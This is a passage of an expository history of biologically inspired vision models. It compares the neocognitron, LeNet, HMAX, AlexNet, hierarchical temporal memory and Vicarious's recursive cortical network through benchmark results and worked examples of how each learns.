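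Systems integrators tested the reader independently in 1995 and found it better than its commercial competitors. Several American banks had used it since June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per day in two places and millions per month in another. The neocognitron never had comparable outside confirmation. LeCun and colleagues credited the improvement to the network, a larger training set, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and software that was easier to adjust.

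### The neocognitron twenty years on

Fukushima meanwhile kept improving his own network. In an early test on ETL-1, a Japanese collection of handwritten characters, it classified 92.7% of digits correctly by using two thresholds for the S-cells. A high threshold during training makes each plane specialise in a narrow feature. A lower threshold during recognition lets several planes respond to a slightly deformed stroke, so a small change in the stroke no longer replaces one active cell with another. Fukushima explains that higher stages can then detect the similarity between the original and deformed strokes.

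*ネオコグニトロンの実用化* (roughly, "Putting the neocognitron to practical use"), a 1996 technical report from Osaka University, raised the score to 97.4% with more training examples and a new learning method for the highest stage. *Neocognitron of a new version* (Fukushima, 2001) reached 98.5% after further changes, such as a ring of inhibition around the inputs to each C-cell. Fukushima's 2003 journal paper reported 98.6% on 3,000 test digits after training on 3,000 others.

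| System | Training digits | Test digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 | 7,291 handwritten, 2,549 printed | 2,007 handwritten, 700 printed | 3.4% |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.95% |
| Neocognitron, 2003 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.4% |

The three systems can't be ranked by the last column because digit collections differ too much in difficulty. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes some extreme cases. The Bell Labs group's first collection came from twelve cooperative friends who wrote each digit in a box, and several recognisers soon exceeded 99% on it. In the zip-code test set, about 2% of the digits were so badly cut that they were often unrecognisable, which limited the score of any method. In a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, programs with less than 1% error on digits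 from census workers did much worse on digits from high-school students.

The amount of training data also differed. LeNet-5 improved as its training set grew from 15,000 to 60,000 digits, so it would probably have done worse with 3,000. On the other hand, Fukushima had spent two decades revising the neocognitron's structure, and its highest stage used labels. The result does show that mostly local learning could work on handwritten digits, but measuring how much accuracy it lost would require testing both networks on the same data.

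### Who invented convolutional networks

The usual story centres on LeCun. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularised backpropagation, and LeCun, who spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, used it at Bell Labs to train networks deep enough to recognise handwriting.

Schmidhuber places the main steps in the development of convolutional networks in Japan, in a timeline from August 2025 carried on OKX's page of trending posts, *Trendaavat aiheet*. By his account, Fukushima had the basic architecture by 1979. In 1987 Alex Waibel used backpropagation to train speech networks that shared weights along one dimension, time. In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues used it to train two-dimensional convolutional networks to recognise characters, a year before LeCun's papers. Schmidhuber traces the modern form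 of backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970.

LeCun's papers trace the layout to earlier work, crediting the alternation of feature detection and reduced resolution to the neocognitron, and local receptive fields to work on the perceptron around 1960. For weight sharing, one of the 1989 papers cites a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and the 1998 paper cites the neocognitron as well.

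The disagreement is therefore about who first trained such a network by backpropagation. Schmidhuber's dates put Waibel first for one-dimensional networks and Zhang first for two-dimensional ones, although the contents list of his earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks An Overview*, places backpropagation for convolutional networks under 1989. LeCun's group has a stronger claim to the large comparisons with other methods and to the commercial system. Backpropagation, unlike the layout, did not come from a model of the visual cortex.

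### HMAX

In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio of MIT used a similar hierarchy to model the cortex itself. *Hierarchical models of object recognition in cortex* describes their model, later known as HMAX, which alternates template matching with a maximum operation. The first layer detects short edges at several angles and sizes. The next takes the strongest response from neighbouring detectors tuned to the same angle. Another pair of layers does the same for combinations of edges, and units at the top respond to particular views of an object.

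In later versions a template-matching unit computes

u = exp(−β·‖x − p‖²)

where x is the input, p is the stored template and β sets how strict the match must be. A perfect match gives 1. With β = 1, a squared distance of 0.5 gives 0.61 and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.14.

Taking the maximum preserves a strong response from one detector that averaging would dilute. Suppose one of four neighbouring detectors detects its feature and responds 0.9, while the other three respond 0.1. In a cluttered patch without the feature, all four respond 0.4. A unit that averages these responses gives 0.3 for the feature and 0.4 for the clutter, while a unit that takes the maximum gives 0.9 and 0.4. Averaging does smooth out random noise, and Fukushima kept a form of it in the neocognitron. According to Schmidhuber's critique, Juyang Weng had already introduced the maximum operation in 1992.

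Riesenhuber and Poggio tested the model on computer-generated objects like bent paperclips, which other researchers had shown to monkeys. Its top units tolerated changes in position, size and viewing angle about as well as cells in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. It was still unknown whether the model could handle photographs.

Thomas Serre, Poggio and others extended it to photographs. Their version stored patches from natural images as intermediate templates, without an error signal, and trained an ordinary classifier on the final responses. Serre, Wolf and colleagues tested the model on Caltech-101, which contains photographs in 101 object categories, in *Robust Object Recognition with Cortex-Like Mechanisms* (2007). With a small number of training examples per category, the model classified somewhat over 40% of photographs correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

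That score was respectable but not the best. In 2006 Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce had reached 64.6% with 30 training images per category, using hand-designed local features and a record of roughly where each one occurred in the image. Mutch and Lowe raised a modified HMAX to 56%. The neuroscience model could compete with computer vision methods on photographs, but it trailed one that was not presented as a model of the cortex.

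The comparison with people was more favourable. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, asked 24 people whether a photograph contained an animal. Each photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds, and a mask of visual noise followed 30 milliseconds later to limit further processing. The people were right about 80% of the time and the model about 82%. Both did best when the animal's whole body was close to the camera and worst when it was far away.

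The model and people could get similar total scores while making different mistakes, so their shared pattern of difficulty better supports the idea that one sweep of signals up the visual hierarchy is enough for this task. People did better when the mask came later, which suggests that they then used processes, perhaps including feedback, that the model lacked.

### ImageNet in 2012

The comparison with neurons came after convolutional networks had moved from digits to photographs. ImageNet's annual competition supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers for each test image, and its response counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

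Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with the system now known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used classifiers built on hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of images. A single network had an error of about 18%, still well below the runner-up's.

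AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Its units replaced negative values with zero, as Fukushima's S-cells did, and it reduced the resolution by taking maxima, as HMAX did. Backpropagation set all of its weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

AlexNet also had a part taken from the brain, which divided each unit's activity by a measure of the activity of units for other features at the same position. Its designers compared this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and the neocognitron's C-layers had used a similar division. The paper reports that including this step lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. In 2014, however, Simonyan and Zisserman found that it gave no benefit in deeper networks and increased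 memory use and computation time, so its benefit depended on the rest of the network.

### From accuracy to neurons

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues asked whether networks that recognise objects well also resemble the brain. They recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at 5,760 images of 64 objects in varying positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the outputs of a model's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then used it to predict the responses to the others.

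The top layer of the study's best network predicted 48.5% of the repeatable variation in the inferotemporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best of the earlier models tested, which included HMAX. The layer below was the best predictor of responses in V4, an intermediate visual area. Nobody had fitted the network's internal features to neural recordings. Across the many candidate networks, those that recognised objects more accurately generally predicted the neurons better.

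The similarity between the network and the neurons went beyond shared information about object categories. Yamins and colleagues tested this with an idealised model that had perfect information about each object's category, and it predicted the neurons' responses less well than the network did.

The result is weak evidence about how the brain learns. The researchers had found their network mainly by an automated search over possible structures, not by ordinary backpropagation. Another 2014 study from the same laboratory found that networks like AlexNet, trained by backpropagation, matched the inferotemporal cortex about as well. Two different ways of optimising for the task thus gave similar representations, and the brain might arrive at them in a third way. The networks in both studies kept the hierarchical layout, so the studies did not test brain-derived structure against learning.

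Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy and fit to the brain rose together only until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet images correctly on the first guess. Beyond that, more accurate networks were not reliably more brain-like. The result contradicted a view that had seemed right for a few years, that better computer vision would automatically produce better models of the brain.

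In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, presented in 2025, Gokce and Schrimpf trained and tested more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of data. As networks and datasets grew, the networks' behaviour in object recognition kept getting closer to people's, but their fit to neural recordings levelled off. Architectures with more visual structure built in, such as convolutional ones, reached a given fit with less computation.

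Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, are more pessimistic. Across three benchmarks, they found that networks' fit to primate perception and neural responses was levelling off, and in some cases getting worse, as the networks approached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that these networks may use visual strategies that primates do not, and they want vision scientists to develop algorithms from biology instead of relying on progress in AI.

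The two papers report similar results for neural responses but different results for behaviour, possibly because behaviour can be compared in more than one way. A network can confuse the same objects as people while using different parts of the image. Serre's group had found evidence of this in 2022 by asking people to mark the regions that mattered for recognising an object. Among recent networks, the more accurate ones relied on regions that matched the human choices less well. Limits in the recordings or the fitting method could also make scores level off, but would not readily explain a decline.

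## Hawkins's memory-prediction theory and its Bayesian models, 2004 to 2022

Convolutional networks usually learn from separate, still images. Jeff Hawkins thought this left out something essential about the cortex, whose input never stops changing. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he proposed the memory-prediction theory, which holds that the cortex stores sequences of patterns in a hierarchy and constantly uses them to predict its next input.

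Suppose someone is listening to a familiar tune. A low region of the cortex receives one note after another. Once it recognises the sequence, it passes a "name" for the whole tune to the region above. This name is a pattern of activity that stays the same while the notes change. The higher region therefore receives input that changes more slowly, and it can store sequences of names as the lower one stores sequences of notes. Signals also travel downwards, so if the higher region has identified the tune, the lower one can predict the next note.

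The same idea could explain how people recognise objects from different angles. The image of a chair changes continuously as someone walks past it, even though the chair stays the same. George and Hawkins, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition using Bayesian Inference on Hierarchical Sequences*, proposed that the cortex handles this by learning sequences at every level. *Generating Adaptive Behaviour within a Memory-Prediction Framework* points out that such a system's only objective is to model its input accurately, so it needs no labels.

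Hawkins expected machines built on the theory to understand speech, interpret video and drive cars. He thought later machines might find patterns in data that people cannot sense directly, such as readings from weather sensors around the world. Machines can now do the first three tasks, but mainly with networks trained by backpropagation.

The book contained no mathematical formulation. Dileep George, then a doctoral student at Stanford, restated the theory in Bayesian terms, as a calculation of how probable each explanation of the input is. He and Hawkins described an early model in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Invariant Pattern Recognition in the Visual Cortex* (2005) and gave a fuller account in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009). This Bayesian version of the theory is the first generation of hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM.

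### How a node learns

First-generation HTM is a tree of identical nodes. In one network for images of 16 by 16 pixels, each of the 16 first-level nodes receives a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Each of the four second-level nodes receives the outputs of four first-level nodes, and a single node at the top identifies the object.

The network trains on short films that a program makes by sliding each picture around. Every node below the top stores the patterns that occur in its patch, counts how often each pattern follows each of the others, and then groups patterns that tend to occur close together in time. This method assumes that two patterns in quick succession probably come from the same object, however different they look.

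Suppose a node has a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and has stored three patterns: a vertical bar in the left column, a vertical bar in the middle column, and a horizontal bar in the middle row. The table gives invented counts of what came next during training, with probabilities in brackets.

| Current pattern | Next: left bar | Next: middle bar | Next: horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar | 10 (0.20) | 36 (0.72) | 4 (0.08) |
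| Middle bar | 36 (0.72) | 10 (0.20) | 4 (0.08) |
| Horizontal bar | 4 (0.20) | 4 (0.20) | 12 (0.60) |

The node groups patterns by how likely they are to follow one another. It starts a group with a well-connected pattern, here the left vertical bar, and adds the pattern most likely to follow it, the middle vertical bar. The middle bar's strongest link leads back to the left bar, so the group is complete and the horizontal bar forms another. Grouping by overlap would put a vertical bar with the horizontal one, because the two vertical bars have no pixels in common, while each shares one pixel with the horizontal bar.

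This is the method's main advance over Hebbian learning from single images, which has trouble with this kind of case. An HTM node learns what to pool, whereas Fukushima fixed in advance which S-cells each C-cell in the neocognitron would pool. In principle, the node could learn to tolerate rotation or changes in lighting in the same way as changes in position.

Training proceeds one level at a time. A pattern in a higher node is a combination of groups, such as "vertical bar from the first child, horizontal bar from the second". Only the top node uses labels.

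### How beliefs travel through the tree

After training, nodes exchange probabilities by belief propagation, a method for combining evidence across a network of linked variables. If the node above receives the middle bar with its bottom pixel missing, the input differs from the stored middle bar in one pixel, from the horizontal bar in three and from the left bar in five. The node gives each stored pattern an activation y = exp(−β·d), the formula that HMAX uses to match templates, where d is here the number of pixels that differ. With β = 1, the activations are 0.368 for the middle bar, 0.050 for the horizontal bar and 0.007 for the left bar.

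The node then averages the activations in each group, weighting each pattern by how common it is. The two vertical bars are equally common, so their group gets (0.368 + 0.007)/2, or 0.187, and the horizontal group gets 0.050. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 79% and 21%. A damaged bar in the left column would have given the same result, so the message the parent receives does not depend on the bar's position.

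The parent multiplies the messages from its children. If a second child gives 60% to its horizontal group and 40% to its vertical one, the parent's pattern "vertical, then horizontal" scores 0.79 × 0.6 = 0.47, and "vertical, then vertical" scores 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.32. The multiplication assumes that the children's evidence is independent.

A node can also use the recent past. In the full model each group is a Markov chain, a set of patterns with a probability for every step from one to another. The node updates its support for pattern c in group g by

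α(c, g) at time t = y(c) · Σ P(c | c′, g) · α(c′, g) at time t − 1

The sum runs over the patterns c′ that could have come just before. Suppose that after the previous frame, the node gave the left bar and the horizontal bar support of 0.5 each. Within the vertical group, the middle bar follows the left bar with probability 0.72/0.92, or 0.78. This group therefore predicts the damaged middle bar, and its share rises from 79% to 85%.

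Messages from the parent work in a similar way. If the parent's message gives an 80% probability that the patch belongs to a horizontal bar, the node combines this with its own evidence from the single frame. The vertical group gets 0.79 × 0.2 = 0.158 and the horizontal group gets 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, so the horizontal bar becomes slightly more probable. In the 2009 model, however, the parent's message changes only the node's own belief and what it sends down to its children. It doesn't change what the node sends up, so feedback cannot improve the network's answer.

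### Matching the equations to cortical layers

George and Hawkins assigned each of these calculations to a layer of the cortex. Cells in layer 4, the main entry point for sensory signals, would detect the stored patterns. Layers 2 and 3 would keep track of sequences, layer 5 would calculate the final belief, and layer 6 would send messages down the hierarchy.

Some physiological findings fit the scheme. The equations require cells in layers 2 and 3 to multiply their input from below by their input from the side, and an earlier experiment had found that simultaneous signals from both directions produced a response larger than their sum. Independent findings also support the general idea that the cortex combines evidence from below with context from above. According to Ferrier, when an animal views an illusory contour or an ambiguous image, the first responses in its primary visual cortex match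 the input, while slightly later ones partly match what it perceives.

Other parts of the model were guesses. It needs a timing signal, which George and Hawkins attributed to certain cells in the thalamus because of their suitable connections. They acknowledged that "there is nothing else to support this conjecture" and could not find anyone who had recorded from the cells. They also predicted that layers 2 and 3 contain two classes of cell, only one of which connects to feedback fibres, but no data existed to test this.

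They argued that evolution was unlikely to produce a circuit that depended on an exact match between function and layer, so the theory should allow exceptions. Allowing exceptions is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The circuit covers recognition after learning has finished and leaves out the inhibitory cells, which they thought were necessary for learning. It does not explain how the cortex would divide a table of transitions into groups, a step the software performed with a standard graph-partitioning algorithm.

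### Numenta's results

Numenta tested HTM on *Pictures*, a set of simple black-and-white line drawings in 48 categories, such as cat, dog and table lamp. The test images were distorted and noisy versions of the training images. A network that grouped patterns by time at its first level only recognised 49% of them. Grouping by time at the higher levels as well raised this to 72%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, recognised 35%. The improvement is good evidence that temporal grouping helped on this task, though Numenta had made both the drawings and the distortions.

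George and Hawkins ran a small experiment to test whether a network benefits from prediction during recognition, using four-frame films of drawings moving across a noisy background. The network that used the order of the frames was up to 30% more accurate than one that averaged its outputs over the same number of frames. Nearly all their other results came from single images, which cannot show whether prediction helps.

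George and Hawkins tested HTM on Caltech-101, a set of photographs that researchers had also used to test HMAX. For this test, they replaced the learned patterns at the first level with Gabor filters, ready-made detectors of edges at particular angles. The network classified 50% of the photographs correctly with 15 training images per category and 62% with 30, slightly less than Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce had achieved in 2006. George and Hawkins had not tried to optimise the score, because they doubted that the dataset was a good test of a system's general ability. They only wanted to confirm that HTM's score was within the usual range, which it was.

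### An independent test

Davide Maltoni of the University of Bologna, who had no business connection with Numenta, wrote his own version of the software. In *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2011), he compared it with other methods on three datasets. The first contained printed digits that a program had stretched, rotated and shifted. The second was Numenta's set of line drawings, with 453 training images and 8,941 test images. The third, USPS, contained the handwritten zip-code digits that LeCun's group had used in 1989.

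Maltoni also changed how HTM groups patterns. The original method puts each pattern in exactly one group, which is a problem when a pattern lies between two, so he let patterns belong to several. He also chose groups by their stability, the probability that the next pattern will belong to the same group as the current one. In the example node, the group of vertical bars has a stability of 0.92 and the horizontal bar alone has 0.60, for an average of 0.76. Grouping the left bar with the horizontal one would lower the average to 0.31. Most of the improvement came from letting groups overlap, and the stability criterion usually added little.

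In another version, neighbouring nodes had overlapping receptive fields, like units in convolutional networks. The table shows the percentage of test images each system classified correctly.

| Training images | Nearest neighbour | Fully connected network | LeNet-5 | Original HTM | Revised HTM | Revised HTM, overlapping fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed digits, 50 | 57.9 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
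| Printed digits, 100 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| Printed digits, 250 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| Line drawings, 453 | 23.3 | did not converge | 21.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| USPS, 100 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| USPS, 1,000 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| USPS, 7,291 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 93.3 | 95.6 | 97.1 |

HTM did well with little data, and Maltoni concluded that it compared favourably with existing methods, though much of its success came from his changes. The original HTM scored below LeNet-5 on USPS at every training size, and with the full training set it did worse than nearest neighbour. The revised version, with overlapping fields, beat LeNet-5 at every size. Maltoni cautioned that adding the overlap had also changed the number of nodes and the training films, so the overlap may not explain the whole gain.

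His comparison was mostly careful. He gave the other methods the same shifted copies of the printed digits and drawings that HTM's top level had received, and he stopped training the two neural networks when they did best on the test images, which favoured them. But he adjusted some of HTM's settings for each dataset and kept LeNet-5's existing ones. This may have mattered for the full set of line drawings, where LeNet-5 got 11% of even its training images wrong. On a smaller set with eight categories, it learned the training images almost perfectly and still got only 55% of the test images right, against 84% for the revised HTM. HTM's advantage on distorted drawings therefore seems real, though its size on the full set is doubtful.

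HTM's first level also relied on a form of weight sharing. Maltoni trained one node and copied its patterns and groups to every other node at that level. This copying is no easier to explain biologically than the copying in Fukushima's network.

HTM's greatest weakness was that it scaled poorly. Upper-level nodes stored nearly every new combination they received, so the top node of the revised network held about 64,000 patterns after training on 453 drawings. LeNet-5 had about 51,000 weights regardless of how many digits it was trained on. Overlapping fields increased HTM's training time on the full USPS set from 27 minutes to almost six hours. Maltoni attributed the problem to a code in which each stored pattern represents only one or a few variations of an object. He suggested representing each object by a combination of active units instead, since the number of possible combinations grows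 much faster than the number of units. Numenta was already making such a change in its second-generation HTM.

### Toys instead of digits

Four years later, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, a master's thesis by Maltoni's student Lomonaco (2015), extended the comparison to photographs of toys. Lomonaco used the NORB dataset, which shows 50 toys in five categories from many angles and under different lighting, and tested the systems on toys they had not seen in training.

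| Training images per category | Convolutional network | HTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| 200 | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| 4,860 | 85.0% | 86.2% |

HTM did better with up to 100 images per category, and beyond that the two were about equal. The thesis used Maltoni's implementation of first-generation HTM, which differed considerably from George and Hawkins's design. The first level had 100 fixed filters and did no learning or temporal grouping. After the usual training, a procedure much like backpropagation sent an error signal down from the top node and adjusted the probabilities in the nodes below. Lomonaco did not test how much each of these additions contributed, so the table gives little evidence about the value of learning from time alone.

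A second experiment is more informative on this point, because HTM did not use the error signal with the smaller training sets. The systems trained on some views of all 50 toys and had to recognise other views. With two short training sequences of each toy, HTM named the right category for 86.4% of the images in the easiest test, and the convolutional network for 84.1%. With five sequences, the network scored 95.1% and HTM 92.7%, even though HTM now used the error signal as well. When the task was to name the individual toy, the network usually did better if the test views were close to the training views, and HTM did better if they were further away.

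Lomonaco set out to show that HTM could do better with less data, and his supervisor had written the HTM software, so his study was not a fully independent confirmation. His results are fair evidence that HTM could compete with a small convolutional network based on a 2004 design. But by 2015, much larger convolutional networks had been classifying ImageNet photographs for three years, and neither Maltoni nor Lomonaco tested HTM on that task.

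### Dileep George and the recursive cortical network

George left Numenta and in 2010 founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. In 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. It did not publish the method until 2017, when George and his colleagues described the recursive cortical network in the *Science* paper *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs*.

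The network keeps HTM's hierarchy and exchange of probabilities but no longer learns from sequences in time. It is a generative model, which means it describes how objects could produce an image. It recognizes objects by finding the ones that best explain the image.

The model describes an object's contour separately from its surface. The contour part is a hierarchy of features, each built from smaller features that can shift slightly. The surface part is a grid of patches, each with a colour or texture. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them. A solid black A and an A filled with dots therefore share a contour model, so the network does not need examples of every combination of shape and surface. Its designers based this separation on evidence from neuroscience that the visual cortex processes outlines and surfaces partly separately.

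A model that lets features shift must also keep them from drifting apart, a problem Fukushima faced with the letter A. The recursive cortical network handles this with sideways connections that make neighbouring parts of a contour shift together. If each of ten pieces of a stroke can move one pixel left, stay in place, or move one pixel right, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arrangements, many of them broken lines. If the shifts of neighbouring pieces can differ by at most one pixel, only 8,119 arrangements remain, and in these the stroke can still bend but stays connected.

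A fast upward pass first calculates an optimistic score for each possible letter at each position. Many of the resulting candidates are false, because letters that touch or overlap create accidental shapes. The network then takes the promising candidates one at a time and sends messages back down to find the arrangement of contours that fits each one best. It drops candidates that do not fit the image, and a final step chooses the set of letters that together best account for it. Feedback is therefore essential to recognition in this network, whereas it could not change the answer in the 2009 HTM.

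To solve Google's reCAPTCHA, George and his colleagues trained the network on clean letters in a similar font, with a few rotations of each, and used some real CAPTCHAs to adjust its settings. It solved 66.6% of the reCAPTCHAs in the test, 64.4% of BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1%, so the network broke all four kinds by that standard.

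The researchers also trained a convolutional network on imitation reCAPTCHAs. It reached 89.9% accuracy but needed about 2.3 million training images, some 50,000 times as many as Vicarious's recursive cortical network. Increasing the space between letters by 15% cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 38.4%, and increasing it by 25% cut accuracy to 7%, whereas wider spacing made the task easier for the recursive cortical network. On a benchmark of words cropped from photographs, the recursive cortical network slightly outperformed the best neural network in the comparison, using about 300 times less training data.

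These results are strong evidence that a model with the right built-in assumptions can learn from very few examples. But the designers supplied many of those assumptions, which suit letters especially well. An outline is usually enough to identify a letter, and a word is a row of separate shapes, while a photograph of a dog in long grass has neither property.

Apart from the cropped words, the method seems never to have been extended to natural images in general. There appears to be no published result for it on ImageNet or a comparable collection of photographs. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and in 2022 Alphabet's robotics software company, Intrinsic, bought it for a reported $100 million. George and some fellow researchers joined DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

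## The second HTM and how it learns sequences, 2010 to 2016

In the autumn of 2009, as George and Hawkins were publishing their Bayesian account of the cortex, Numenta reviewed its learning algorithms and decided that they had flaws it could not fix. *May 2010 Numenta newsletter* (2010), a blog post about an update by Hawkins, gives the reasons. The old nodes had to finish learning before they could recognise anything, so they were poorly suited to data that keeps changing. They also scaled poorly, as Maltoni's tests later confirmed. Hawkins wanted software that could recognise a sequence from the middle, as people do when they join a song halfway through and know it at once. He also wanted it to imitate the cortex at the level of neurons and synapses.

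*Comparing the new algorithms to the first generation* (2010), a later post on the same blog, describes two limits that Numenta had admitted in 2007. The software recognised objects from single snapshots, and it learned only which pattern followed which, without taking earlier patterns into account. According to the post, a version from June 2008 had partly fixed both, so these limits alone would hardly have justified starting again.

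A post on Numenta's forum, *HTM vs. bayesian inference (network), predictive coding*, links the end of the Bayesian work to George's departure to found Vicarious. His departure was probably not the only reason, since the rethink began before he founded Vicarious in 2010. The post also argues that a probabilistic model can match a system's predictions without explaining how the system works, and that Numenta wanted the explanation.

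The second generation of HTM, which replaced the first, appeared in November 2010 in a draft white paper with pseudocode but no test results. Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) is a revised version of that paper. Second-generation HTM learns sequences of sparse binary patterns. Its applied form has four parts: an encoder, a spatial pooler, a temporal memory (which the white paper called the temporal pooler) and a classifier.

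### From a number to active minicolumns

The encoder turns each piece of data into a sparse distributed representation, a long string of bits of which only a few are active. Shared active bits indicate similarity. For numbers, the encoder activates a block of neighbouring bits whose position depends on the value. If the block is five bits wide and moves one place per unit, 10 and 11 share four active bits, while 10 and 20 share none. For unrelated symbols, such as letters in an artificial sequence, the encoder can give each one a random set of active bits.

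The spatial pooler converts this string into activity among 2,048 minicolumns, small groups of cells that all receive the same input. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, connected each minicolumn to a random half of the input bits. The pooler counts each minicolumn's active input bits. The 40 minicolumns with the highest counts become active and suppress the others, so just under 2% are active however many input bits are active.

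In the second HTM, every potential synapse has a "permanence" between 0 and 1. Its weight is 1 if its permanence is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The white paper gives 0.2 as an example of the threshold, and the later simulations used 0.5. When a minicolumn wins, its synapses from active bits gain permanence and those from inactive bits lose it. This Hebbian rule resembles the way the neocognitron strengthened the winners of its competitions.

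The pooler also helps minicolumns that rarely win by multiplying their counts of active inputs. With a boost of 1.5, a minicolumn with 45 active inputs scores 67.5 and beats an unboosted one with 60.

Little of this learning took place in the published sequence experiments. Cui and colleagues kept the connections into the minicolumns at their random starting values, so their results depend on what the temporal memory learned.

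### Cells that predict

"Ate" and "eight" sound the same, but a listener expects different words after "I ate" and "I have eight". Numenta used this example to argue that the brain must represent the same sound differently in different contexts. The temporal memory does this with the 32 cells inside each minicolumn, or 65,536 cells in all.

Hawkins and Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, gave each cell 128 segments. Each segment represents a stretch of dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and has up to 40 synapses from other cells in the network. If more than about 15 of its connected synapses come from active cells, the segment becomes active and puts its cell into a "predictive state". The cell does not fire yet, but it will have an advantage at the next step.

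When the next input arrives, the rule for each winning minicolumn is simple:

- If any of its cells are in the predictive state, only those cells fire.
- If none are, all 32 fire. This is called bursting, and it signals that the input was unexpected.

The algorithm then adjusts the segments. If a cell was in the predictive state and then fired, each synapse on the segment that predicted it gains 0.1 of permanence if its source cell was active at the previous step, and loses 0.1 otherwise. If the minicolumn burst, the algorithm trains the segment in it that came closest to matching the previous activity. If no segment matches, it creates one on a little-used cell, with synapses to a sample of the cells that were just active. These synapses start with a permanence of 0.21, which is too low to have any effect until the transition has recurred several times. When a segment makes a wrong prediction,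 its synapses lose 0.01 each.

The rule uses no error signal from the output, but it needs some way to compare the cells in a minicolumn and choose one. Forgetting is slower for well-established patterns, because a synapse at 1.0 has to lose 0.1 five times, or 0.01 fifty times, before it falls to the threshold of 0.5.

### ABCD and XBCY

Hawkins and Ahmad illustrate the method with two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. Both contain BC, so a network that uses only the current letter cannot predict whether D or Y follows C.

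For example, in an untrained network where each letter activates its own 40 minicolumns, nothing predicts A, so all 1,280 cells in A's minicolumns fire. B comes next and is also unpredicted, so all the cells in its minicolumns fire too. In each of B's minicolumns, the learning rule picks one cell and gives it a segment with synapses to some of the cells that fired for A. These 40 cells are B′. Three more presentations raise the permanence of the new synapses from 0.21 to 0.31, 0.41 and then 0.51, which is above the threshold. From then on, A puts the B′ cells into the predictive state, and when B follows A, only those cells fire. A set of cells in C's minicolumns, C′, can now learn to follow B′ specifically, and a set D′ in D's minicolumns can learn to follow C′.

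In the sequence XBCY, X does not activate the segments on B′, so B bursts again and the rule picks another set of cells, B″. As long as B bursts, the B′ cells are also active, so the network still predicts C′ and then D. Once X reliably predicts B″, the B′ cells stay silent after X. C then arrives unpredicted and bursts, and the rule picks a new set, C″, which learns to follow B″. A set Y″ then learns to follow C″. Some Y cells may meanwhile have learned to follow C′, but the small penalty for wrong predictions gradually weakens those links.

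Context therefore spreads along a sequence one letter at a time. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that the number of presentations needed for perfect prediction grows in proportion to the length of the shared part.

| Input so far | Active cells | Cells in the predictive state |
|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,280 cells in A's minicolumns | B′ |
| A, B | B′ | C′ |
| A, B, C | C′ | D′ |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y″ |
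| B with nothing before it | All 1,280 cells in B's minicolumns | C′ and C″ |
| B, C with nothing before them | C′ and C″ | D′ and Y″ |

C′ and C″ lie in the same 40 minicolumns, so both represent C, but they share few cells. If the rule picks one of the 32 cells in each minicolumn at random, the two sets have on average 40/32, or 1.25, cells in common. If a segment on a D′ cell has 20 synapses to C′ cells, on average fewer than one of those synapses will be active when C″ fires, far below the 15 or so the segment needs. The network therefore predicts D after C if A came earlier, and Y if X did.

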